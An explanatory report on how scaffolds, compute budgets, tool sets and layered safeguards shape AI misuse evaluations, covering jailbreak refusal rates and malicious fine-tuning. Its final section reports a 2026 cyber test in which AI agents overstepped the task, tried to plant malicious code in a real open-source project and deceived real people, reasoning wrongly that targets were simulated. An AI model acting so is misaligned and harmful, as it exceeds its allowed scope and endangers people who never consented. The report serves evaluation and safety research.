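The best-known demonstration that a scaffold can greatly change a test score dates from 2024. Meta had published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. Some tests involved buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a section of memory than that section can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on these, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

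Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received a whole program and had to reply with the input that would exploit it, without first writing out any reasoning. In Project Naptime, they gave models the tools a human researcher would use. The models could look up parts of the program, write and run Python scripts, and use a debugger to see what the program did at each point. They had up to 16 steps, and the system automatically checked whether an attack had succeeded.

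With Project Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten. Extra attempts alone would not have achieved this, since the model reached only 20% after 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt. But Project Naptime added room to reason, tools and automatic checking all at once, so its results do not show which mattered most.

The other results from Project Naptime were less dramatic. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 4% with one attempt, and Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models struggle to coordinate so many tools. On a second class of tests, after they removed an unintended shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% on its first attempt with the new scaffold and 26% without it. After 20 attempts, the scores were 55% and 32%. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash model scored 26% on the buffer overflow tests after 20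 attempts with the tools, and 72% when the prompt stated that it had to find and exploit a flaw.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use Project Naptime to argue that a model's failure on a test cannot set an upper limit on its abilities, because the model may succeed with a later scaffold. The example supports their argument, but professional security researchers built that scaffold, so in 2024 the 71% score was better evidence of what experts could get from GPT-4 Turbo than of what a novice could.

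More recent comparisons differ on how much the scaffold matters. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning. One alternated between thinking and acting, one planned everything first, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which may account for part of the gap.

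Among Anthropic's three models, the most capable gained most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This suggests that better models may not soon make the choice of scaffold unimportant.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports almost the opposite. METR compared Claude Code and OpenAI's similar product Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds on long tasks. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, no better than a coin toss, and Codex with GPT-5 won in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's computing budget barely changed its result.

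The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in what people can do with AI came from programs like Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's own scaffold is almost certainly worse. METR's comparison does not show that its scaffold is worse for autonomous work. But METR points out that people mostly use these programs interactively and check the work as it goes. A test without a user could therefore miss much of the programs' value.

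These results are easier to reconcile given what each study compared. Project Naptime compared a model giving a single answer without tools to one that had tools and could take many steps, while METR compared two working agents. RAND's change from a chat window to an agent was more like Project Naptime's, so METR's result is not evidence that RAND's tools contributed little. It does suggest that a different agent program might have solved the same challenges just as well.

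### How much computing to allow

Testers usually limit how long an agent can work on a task, because longer runs cost more. They set the limit in tokens, which are pieces of text typically a little shorter than a word. A low limit may have had little effect on the results when models got stuck early, but newer models can make good use of far more tokens.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests with Irregular in which recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, estimates the length of cyber task that a leading model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million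 tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the budget, each adding about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens. The model would seem nearly harmless to a tester who stopped at 2 million tokens, while a tester who kept raising the budget to find the model's limit might run out of money before reaching it.

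Of the tools in the table, a larger token budget requires the least from the user. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on the simulated network attack by up to 59%, and AISI notes that the operator needed no particular technical skill to do this.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced attackers could do, while results at low budgets are more relevant to people with few resources. At current prices, though, people with few resources may also be able to afford high budgets. UK AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Someone in Zhang's lowest financial tier, with just under $1,000, could pay for nearly 100 average runs. A tight token limit in a test of novices therefore needs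 a justification other than their lack of money.

More computing helps on some tasks much more than on others. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with five runs per task. Computing budgets far above the usual level raised scores by about 12 percentage points on difficult mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, but by almost nothing on medical questions. Scores on software tasks also rose little, partly because testers already allow large budgets for them.

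Extra computing helps agents most when they can find out whether an attempt worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added about 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and about 9 when it did not. In the cyber tests, the agent also learned when it had succeeded. That is fairly realistic, since an intruder can usually tell whether a password or an attack has worked. Someone planning laboratory work may not know for weeks, so the cyber results probably overstate how much extra computing would help with that work.

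Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As an invented example, suppose that runs capped at $2 succeed 1% of the time, runs capped at $10 succeed 30% of the time, and runs capped at $50 succeed 40% of the time. If every run used its full budget, a success would cost $200, $33 and $125 respectively. A tester who tried only the smallest budget would overestimate the attacker's cost per success sixfold. But the budget with the lowest cost per success is not always the relevant one, because an attacker who needs to break into one particular system may pay $50 a run to raise the chance of success from 30% to 40%.

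### Models that operate scientific software

Biological design software has existed for years, but it has been little use to people who couldn't operate it. A language model could remove that obstacle by running the software for them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for biological agents, notes that general-purpose models already perform strongly on research tasks when they have suitable tools. Testing only the language model or only the software would miss what a user could do with both.

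Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested the combination in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*. They asked 15 models to plan a protein-design project with potential for misuse, and then to carry out eight steps of it on a computer. Each model had ten tries at each task. Seven models refused everything, so the test didn't show whether they could have done the work. Only Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps.

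Multiplying Gemini 3 Pro's success rates for the eight steps gives a chance of about 3% that it would complete them all perfectly in one pass. The real figure could be lower, because the test supplied correct results from earlier steps where a later one needed them, so mistakes did not accumulate. It could also be higher, because the model could submit only one answer per task, whereas a user could ask it to try again.

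Cai and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 11 specialists, who worked without AI. The best models beat the specialists' average at planning the project and interpreting the design software's output. Specialists who had used such tools before scored 94% at operating the software, those with less direct experience scored 72%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86%. A model at that level might be more help to a biologist who had never used the software than to one who already knew it well, although the study did not measure uplift.

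The scaffold affected these results too. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, often stopped before finishing the work. Excluding those runs raises their scores at operating the design software from 48% and 29% to 96% and 97%, though the higher figures are uncertain because only a handful of runs remain. A user could write a simple loop that tells the model to continue whenever it stops, so a scaffold without one may make such models look much less capable than they are.

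However, Cai and colleagues had already installed the software and its dependencies. Setup can take considerable expertise and computing resources, and the study did not test whether the models could do this. A test of uplift among novices would have to include installation, because novices might not get past that step.

### Too many combinations to test

Ten optional tools, each either on or off, give:

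2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations

Ten tools, each either available or not, make 1,024 possible sets. Testing each set with three computing budgets would raise the total to 3,072. Even with a single budget, only 64 attacker profiles would produce 65,536 pairings of a profile with a set of tools.

Automated tests of every tool combination would be expensive but possible. UK AISI's cyber tests include 71 tasks with five runs each, or 355 runs per combination. At that rate, testing all 1,024 combinations would take 363,520 runs and cost about $3.6 million at $10 per run. A large company could afford that once, but hardly for every model and every update. Human trials of every combination would be infeasible, since 75 people per combination would mean recruiting 76,800 participants. Even Starace's small experiment, with 15 pairings of model and scaffold, called for 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished.

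The quickest shortcut is to test the model with every tool switched on. This requires testing only one combination, and it suits a developer who wants to know whether there is any cause for concern. It assumes that extra tools never lower performance, which is often false. Gundlach and colleagues found that the same scaffold improved some models and made others worse, and Project Naptime's tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Testers therefore need to adjust the full set, remove any tools that lower performance, and report the best result they find. They also can't tell from a high score how many users could achieve it, because few users will have all ten tools.

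Removing one tool at a time takes 11 tests, one with all ten tools and one without each tool. The results can show a developer which tool to restrict, if users cannot easily replace that tool. But they are misleading when tools depend on each other. The invented success rates below are for two pairs of tools, with all other tools left on.

| Tools available | Pair that does the same job | Pair that works only together |
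|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| First only | 40% | 10% |
| Second only | 40% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

If two tools do the same job, removing just one changes nothing, so each looks useless even though removing both would cut success to a quarter. If two tools work only together, removing either one lowers success by 30 points, so adding up the effects would count the same gain twice. Starting with no tools and adding one at a time shows the value of tools that do the same job but misses the value of tools that work only together. Using both methods takes 22 tests and would catch either kind of pair, though not every larger group.

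Software engineers have a way to check for problems caused by pairs of options with fewer tests. With ten on-off options, six well-chosen combinations cover all four possible states of every pair. If one of the six produced an unusually capable system, testers could look into which tools were responsible. The method could still miss a danger that requires three particular tools, or one that appears only when a distracting tool is absent.

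The third approach is to test only the sets of tools that people are most likely to use. A developer might test the product as sold, the same model in a popular agent program, and the model connected to common scientific software, each with the users most likely to have it. This approach is the most useful of the three for estimating total harm, because testers can weight each result by the number of people expected to use that set. However, it depends on a forecast of what people will use, and a determined group may assemble an unusual set because the ordinary tools were not enough.

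Gundlach and colleagues give similar advice to people who rank AI models. To measure a model's typical performance, rankers should test it with the scaffold people will actually have, and to measure its maximum ability, they should try several scaffolds and take the best result. A misuse tester often needs both measurements. It makes sense to start with the full set of tools, carefully adjusted, because a low score there makes testing smaller sets less urgent. If the score is worrying, testing the most likely sets can show which users could reach it, and removing tools can show which ones the developer might withhold.

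Automated runs can do most of this sorting before anyone recruits participants. UK AISI has released a program called optstop that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough, which should reduce the testing needed to compare many sets of tools. But automated scores will understate the value of tools that mainly help the person, such as a clear display of what the agent is doing. Testers who use these scores to choose sets for a human trial should therefore include the product's own interface, whatever its score.

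## Testing with safeguards on or off, and what rules require

The finished product also includes safeguards, which are software that stops misuse, and testers decide whether to leave them on based on what they want to know. A maximum-capability test measures the most that anyone could get out of a model, so testers switch off the safeguards and sometimes train the model further. A product test measures what a particular user can get from the service on sale, so testers leave every safeguard on. Anyone with an account can run a product test, but only the developer can supply a closed model without its safeguards.

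Developers need both results. The maximum shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, and it still matters if the safeguards fail, the company loosens them, or someone steals the model. The product result shows how well the safeguards work at the time of the test.

### Safeguards in layers

Testing with safeguards "off" can mean several things, because companies protect a model in layers, such as trained refusals, account monitoring and classifiers (separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them). A tester can switch off one layer and leave the others on. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, the companies' classifiers were off, so the models tested had some of the products' safeguards but not all.

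SecureBio, the non-profit that helped run the Scale AI trial, tested one model in several of these states before OpenAI released it in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a task on evading the checks companies make before synthesising DNA.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
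| No biological safeguards | Removed | Off | 0% |
| Early version | Present | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version | Present | Off | 100% |
| Three production versions | Present | On | 100% |

A tester who tried only the production versions would have seen a 100% refusal rate every time, and would not have known that the trained refusals in the early version hardly worked on this task. The model scored 69.8% on the task once OpenAI had removed the safeguards, so the 100% refusal rate does not show a lack of ability.

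The weak layer matters even when the product refuses every harmful request in a test. Suppose, as an invented example, that the classifiers and the trained refusals each miss one harmful request in 100, and that their failures are unrelated. Together they would miss one in 10,000. A test with 100 harmful requests would then find no failures 99% of the time with both layers, and 37% of the time with only one. In practice the failures are probably related, because a request that confuses one layer may also confuse the other, so two layers protect less than this calculation implies.

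SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, four days after getting access. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November and released the model on 17 November. Testing each layer separately led to a pre-release fix that a product test could not have prompted.

Refusal rates can also be a crude measure. In some runs, the early version replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio notes that this reduces the direct risk, but that a user might be able to apply the same help to a dangerous sequence.

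Testers also have to decide how to score a refusal. SecureBio excludes refused questions when it scores its knowledge tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the practical virology test with the classifiers off. SecureBio explains that such scores cover only the questions the model answered and don't measure the help a customer would get. In the Scale AI trial, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero when scoring models that worked alone on the long virology task. Two of the four models refused most or all of the task, which lowered the average considerably.

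If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly, it scores 30% when refusals count as zero and 75% when the tester leaves them out. The 30% score suits a test of the product with its safeguards on. The 75% score is a fair estimate of the model's maximum ability only if the refused questions were no harder than the rest, so a better way to estimate that maximum is to test a version that doesn't refuse.

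### A network attack without safeguards or defenders

The latest cyber test from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is a maximum-capability test. Researchers switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had the models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Specialists had reviewed the network's security design, and nobody had planted a way in.

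GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, so the result is solid despite the small number of runs.

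The institute warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the model to defensive work, such as reviewing code for security flaws, and blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. That product would probably have refused a customer who gave it the institute's task. The test shows which capabilities those restrictions have to block, but it does not estimate how often they would fail.

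Misreading a product test would be at least as serious. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them. Someone who tried to write exploits with the public version might have concluded that the model couldn't write them.

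Safeguards are only one reason the Zero Energy result may not carry over to real companies. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that the lack of defenders mattered. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at Irregular's network attack exercises but scored only 52% on evasion exercises, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A model that is much better at breaking in but no better at staying hidden would do especially well on a network without defenders.

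### How refusals affect people in trials

Human trials show what people do after a refusal, which a refusal rate does not measure. In RAND's cyber trial, half of the AI users met refusals, and a fifth of all AI users needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that refusals made participants less efficient. The follow-up count does not show how many people dropped a line of attack, or how large the uplift would have been without refusals.

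The Scale AI trial need not contradict this, because it measured something different. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of AI users gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming the safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. They had language models search participants' written comments for signs of difficulty. After each task, participants had answered general questions about where they got stuck and when the AI was unhelpful or frustrating, but none of these questions mentioned refusals. Someone who met a refusal, soon got an answer anyway and didn't think it worth writing down would count among both RAND's half and Scale AI's 89.6%.

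The 89.6% also calls for caution for two other reasons. The same analysis found refusals no more often in responses from people with AI than in those from the control group, who had no AI to refuse them, so it probably detected refusals poorly. The percentages given for AI users' behaviour also all fit a total of 77, but only 57 people took part, so some may have been counted more than once.

Scale AI's participants could also switch between models from several companies, so a refusal from one model mattered less to them than it would to someone using a single product. To test whether its own safeguards work, a company therefore has to give participants only its own product and watch for people who turn to another model after a refusal.

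Zhang and colleagues argue that misleading answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look for another route. Giving misleading answers would also mislead some honest researchers. Refusal rates would become useless as a measure, since the product might answer every request and still not help anyone misuse it. Only a test of what users achieve would show whether the safeguard worked.

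Persistence matters most where each attempt has a small chance of success. In a September 2026 account of its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's refusals.) If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user would have a 36% chance of at least one success in five attempts and an 83% chance in twenty.

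Attempts are rarely independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse the next. It is therefore better to measure the effect of persistence than to calculate it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a test, in which an automated attacker adjusts its approach based on the model's answers. The model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all n attempts allowed.

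OpenAI ran the card's jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers it uses in production, so the tests measure only one layer of protection. They may also overstate the improvement over older models. OpenAI explains that attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed set specifically to defeat those models.

### Combining the two results

A simple formula connects maximum capability to the product:

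uplift from the product ≈ chance that useful help gets through × uplift without safeguards

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without safeguards raises the success rate from 1% to 11%, and that useful help gets past the safeguards 5% of the time. The product then adds about 0.5 percentage points instead of 10. If the company loosens its classifiers and help gets through 20% of the time, the product adds 2 points. The company can work this out by testing the new classifiers, without repeating an expensive trial with human participants.

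The formula underestimates the risk if the users who are best at getting help are also best at using it. Suppose half of the users get useful help 10% of the time and gain 20 points from it, while the other half never get any and would gain nothing from it. The averages are still 5% and 10 points, so the formula again gives 0.5 points, but the true average gain is 1 point. A company that relies on the calculation should also run a smaller trial with the safeguards on, to check that the estimate is roughly right.

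Product test results go out of date quickly because companies keep adjusting their safeguards. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 7 August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A product test from June would therefore have been out of date by August. The change did not necessarily make Fable 5 more dangerous, since most of the blocked requests may have been harmless, but only a new test could confirm that.

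### Worst-case training of an open-weight model

The product test has little value for an open-weight model, because attackers can remove the safeguards and train the model further. The maximum therefore has to include what further training could add, which an ordinary test with safeguards off would miss.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, before it released its gpt-oss models. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could modify a model. It therefore modified the models itself, as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

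The team produced one version for biology and another for cyberattacks. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them by trial and error, with access to a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking exercises. They then compared both versions with other companies' open-weight models and with closed models.

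Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High danger threshold in both fields. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the larger gpt-oss model did not reach High either. Releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but on most tests an existing one already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

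This test was demanding for its time because OpenAI's staff and training software were better than nearly any attacker could have assembled in 2025. A model that stayed below the threshold in OpenAI's hands was therefore unlikely to cross it soon in anyone else's. The test's weakness is that people can keep improving the model's training and the scaffolds around it for years after its release.

The conclusion also depends on using o3 as the baseline. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as meaningful help for a novice who wants to cause severe harm. When it launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it treated the product as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could give such help. OpenAI was evidently unsure where the threshold lay, so a score below o3's is reassuring only if the company was right to place o3 below that threshold.

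Comparing the model with other open-weight models instead tests whether releasing it would make things worse. This is sensible, but if every developer uses the previous release as the baseline, it leads to the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk add up.

### One model sold as several systems

Companies increasingly sell one model with different safeguards for different customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through programmes that check who they are.

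OpenAI divides its users in a similar way. It planned to give trusted users of GPT-6 Astra more advanced cyber functions after launch, and the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. The same question can therefore get three responses depending on who asks it, and a tester with a new account in good standing will not learn how the model responds to flagged or vetted users.

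The product may also contain more than one model. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards passed queries on some topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Testers who sent Fable 5 biology questions could have measured Opus 4.8 on some of them. The company reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure is useful to customers who worry about interruptions, but since nearly all sessions are harmless, it indicates little about how many dangerous ones the safeguards catch.

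Each version needs to be tested with the people who will have it. Novices are the obvious participants for Fable, because anyone can buy it. Mythos's customers are mostly professionals, and an attacker among them would resemble the lone microbiologist in Zhang's taxonomy, who might well pass a company's checks by holding a legitimate laboratory position. Laboratory trials have not yet tested such people, even with an ordinary product.

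For vetted customers, checks on identity and purpose provide much of the protection that classifiers provide for everyone else. Testing these checks would mean measuring how often someone with bad intentions could pass them, for example by having testers apply under invented identities. It would also mean testing whether the company notices when a vetted customer's behaviour changes. Having few vetted users limits the total harm, which Anterola and colleagues account for with a lower exposure factor for restricted access, but it does not make each user less capable.

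### What the European code requires

The most detailed public rules on testing are European. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in 2025, sets out one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but these developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under this part of the law.

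Although the chapter applies to models and not to the systems built from them, its opening principles mostly prevent companies from ignoring tools. Signatories accept that their assessments should cover, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system's architecture, other software the model may become part of and the computing power available when the model runs. The stated reason is that these can affect how well safeguards work.

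The word "foreseeable" leaves room for argument. A tool the company plans to add next month is clearly foreseeable, and so is a popular agent program already on sale. A company could reasonably say that in 2025 it had not foreseen a particular scaffold from 2026, but it would be harder to claim that it had not expected better scaffolds in general.

Companies must carry out a full assessment at least before they put a model on the market. They identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This process calls for testing with safeguards both on and off, because a company can't tell how much its safeguards have to achieve without estimating what the model can do when they fail.

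Appendix 3 requires these full evaluations to match the effort that realistic misuse actors could put into getting results from a model. They must also match the expected conditions of use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. Researchers had called for similar coverage of users and tools in 2023 and 2024. The company still chooses which actors are realistic, so the requirement is only as strict as the profile it writes, and many profiles in company policies are vague.

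Between full assessments, companies run lighter checks, for which the chapter gives the example of automated tests. These do not have to meet the standard in Appendix 3. Each company decides when to run them and has to justify its choice. The suggested triggers include wider user access, more computing and new "affordances" (things the model has access to). An expansion of the Mythos programme or a new tool in a product would fit this list.

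The suggested triggers for a new assessment do not include loosening a classifier, although the list is not exhaustive and signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. The company's own written triggers therefore largely determine whether a change like the 85% cut in Fable 5's biology blocks would call for a new assessment.

### What companies require of themselves

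Companies set the danger thresholds in their own policies, and the wording of a threshold largely determines which test can show that a model has reached it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to help for a novice, so the direct evidence would come from a trial with novices. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires no user. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

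Automated tests with safeguards off are the natural way to check for that. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses the test questions, with the best scaffolds available. The framework also requires safeguards for internal use of a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI's own staff and systems could otherwise use it without the protections that customers have.

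GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and different pieces of published evidence support different parts of that rating's definition. The tests that InfoQ describes showed that the model could exploit serious unknown flaws in real software, but experts led those tests. Zero Energy showed that it could work alone, but on one simulated network. Irregular's finding that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets counts against the rating if "hardened" means the same thing in both documents. OpenAI's decision is still reasonable, because an attacker could use the model in a way that meets the whole definition before any single test does.

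For its *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy on Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It then released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

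That is the right order, because the capability result determines how strong the product's safeguards have to be. But Mythos 5.1 still has safeguards, though more permissive ones. Where one of them interferes with a test, the score measures what vetted customers can get from the model rather than the model's maximum.

### Reading a system card

Developers publish most of their results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The GPT-6 Astra card labels its tests fairly carefully. OpenAI states that it ran the general harmful-request tests without system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour, and ran the tests on protections for teenagers with those protections on. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*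 (2026), the card rates GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

Even carefully labelled results are easy to misread once someone quotes them elsewhere.

| Published result | What it describes | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs | A model without cyber safeguards, facing no defenders | Any customer can use it to break into a company |
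| GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks | Refusals on prompts written to defeat the model | 8.5% of harmful requests to the product succeed |
| Fable 5's safeguards came into play in under 5% of sessions | All customers, nearly all of them harmless | The safeguards miss most misuse |
| GPT-6.2 Astra refused every screening-evasion request in production | The full product on one task | The model lacks the ability |

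To avoid these mistakes, readers need more than a rating such as High or Critical. They need to know which version of the model produced each result, which safeguards were on and how the tester scored refusals. If people took part in the test, readers also need to know what training and how much time they had, and whether they used the product's own interface and tools.

Outside testers can supply some of the missing detail. SecureBio published its results for each version of GPT-6.2 Astra and reviewed its own work against a transparency standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group focused on independent assessments. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. SecureBio still depended on OpenAI to provide every version without full safeguards, and it had one week with the updated versions before it delivered its final report.

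## Danger, delay and secrecy in realistic tests

The European code asks companies to test with the effort and tools of a realistic attacker. As tests get closer to that standard, they can do more harm, they usually take longer, and testers become less willing to publish the details. The danger became obvious in July 2026, when AI agents in a cyber test run by Britain's AI Security Institute began acting against people not involved in the test.

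### A cyber test that reached real people

The institute was comparing a new simulated network with one it already used. It ran seven models as agents, and each had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers gave the agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to find the models' maximum ability. Both choices were common practice among evaluators.

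On 28 July, three days after the test began, security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. They found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had deceived people to get it accepted. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert and then searched the records of all 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
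|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The table does not reliably show how often each model would behave this way. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long effort. Some later agents also found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent. Even if they had been, the five other models' 44 runs without an incident would be compatible with an average true rate of up to about 6.6%.

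AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance. Those people had not agreed to take part in a test.

The agents overstepped to finish the task, and several features of the test made this more likely. Mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe wrongly that they could succeed only by going beyond the task's intended scope. These mistakes cannot be the whole explanation, because other agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed. The institute had allowed internet access mainly so that agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against people. It had judged the risk of allowing access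 acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

Nobody had told the agents what not to do online. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, the need for such instructions was not clear beforehand, partly because the developers had trained the models to follow rules of conduct. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, told the outlet that the agents had gone beyond the assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition. He thinks a better prompt might have prevented this deception, but that no prompt can rule out every misreading.

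A prohibition on deception would also make the test underestimate what real attackers could do with the model, because they routinely deceive people and would not tell an agent to leave strangers alone. Testers can avoid this by putting simulated people inside a closed network. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a similar method when they investigated the incident for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated copies of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

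Testers can therefore study this behaviour without exposing strangers to it, provided they know what to simulate. In July the institute did not know, and a closed network designed then might well have contained no simulated maintainers. The investigation also suggests that testers should not rely on a model to recognise when a target is real. As AISI (2026) says in a post on the findings, test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

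### Safer cyber tests

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run and reconsider how it designs them. It had made all three changes by 1 October and was resuming most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

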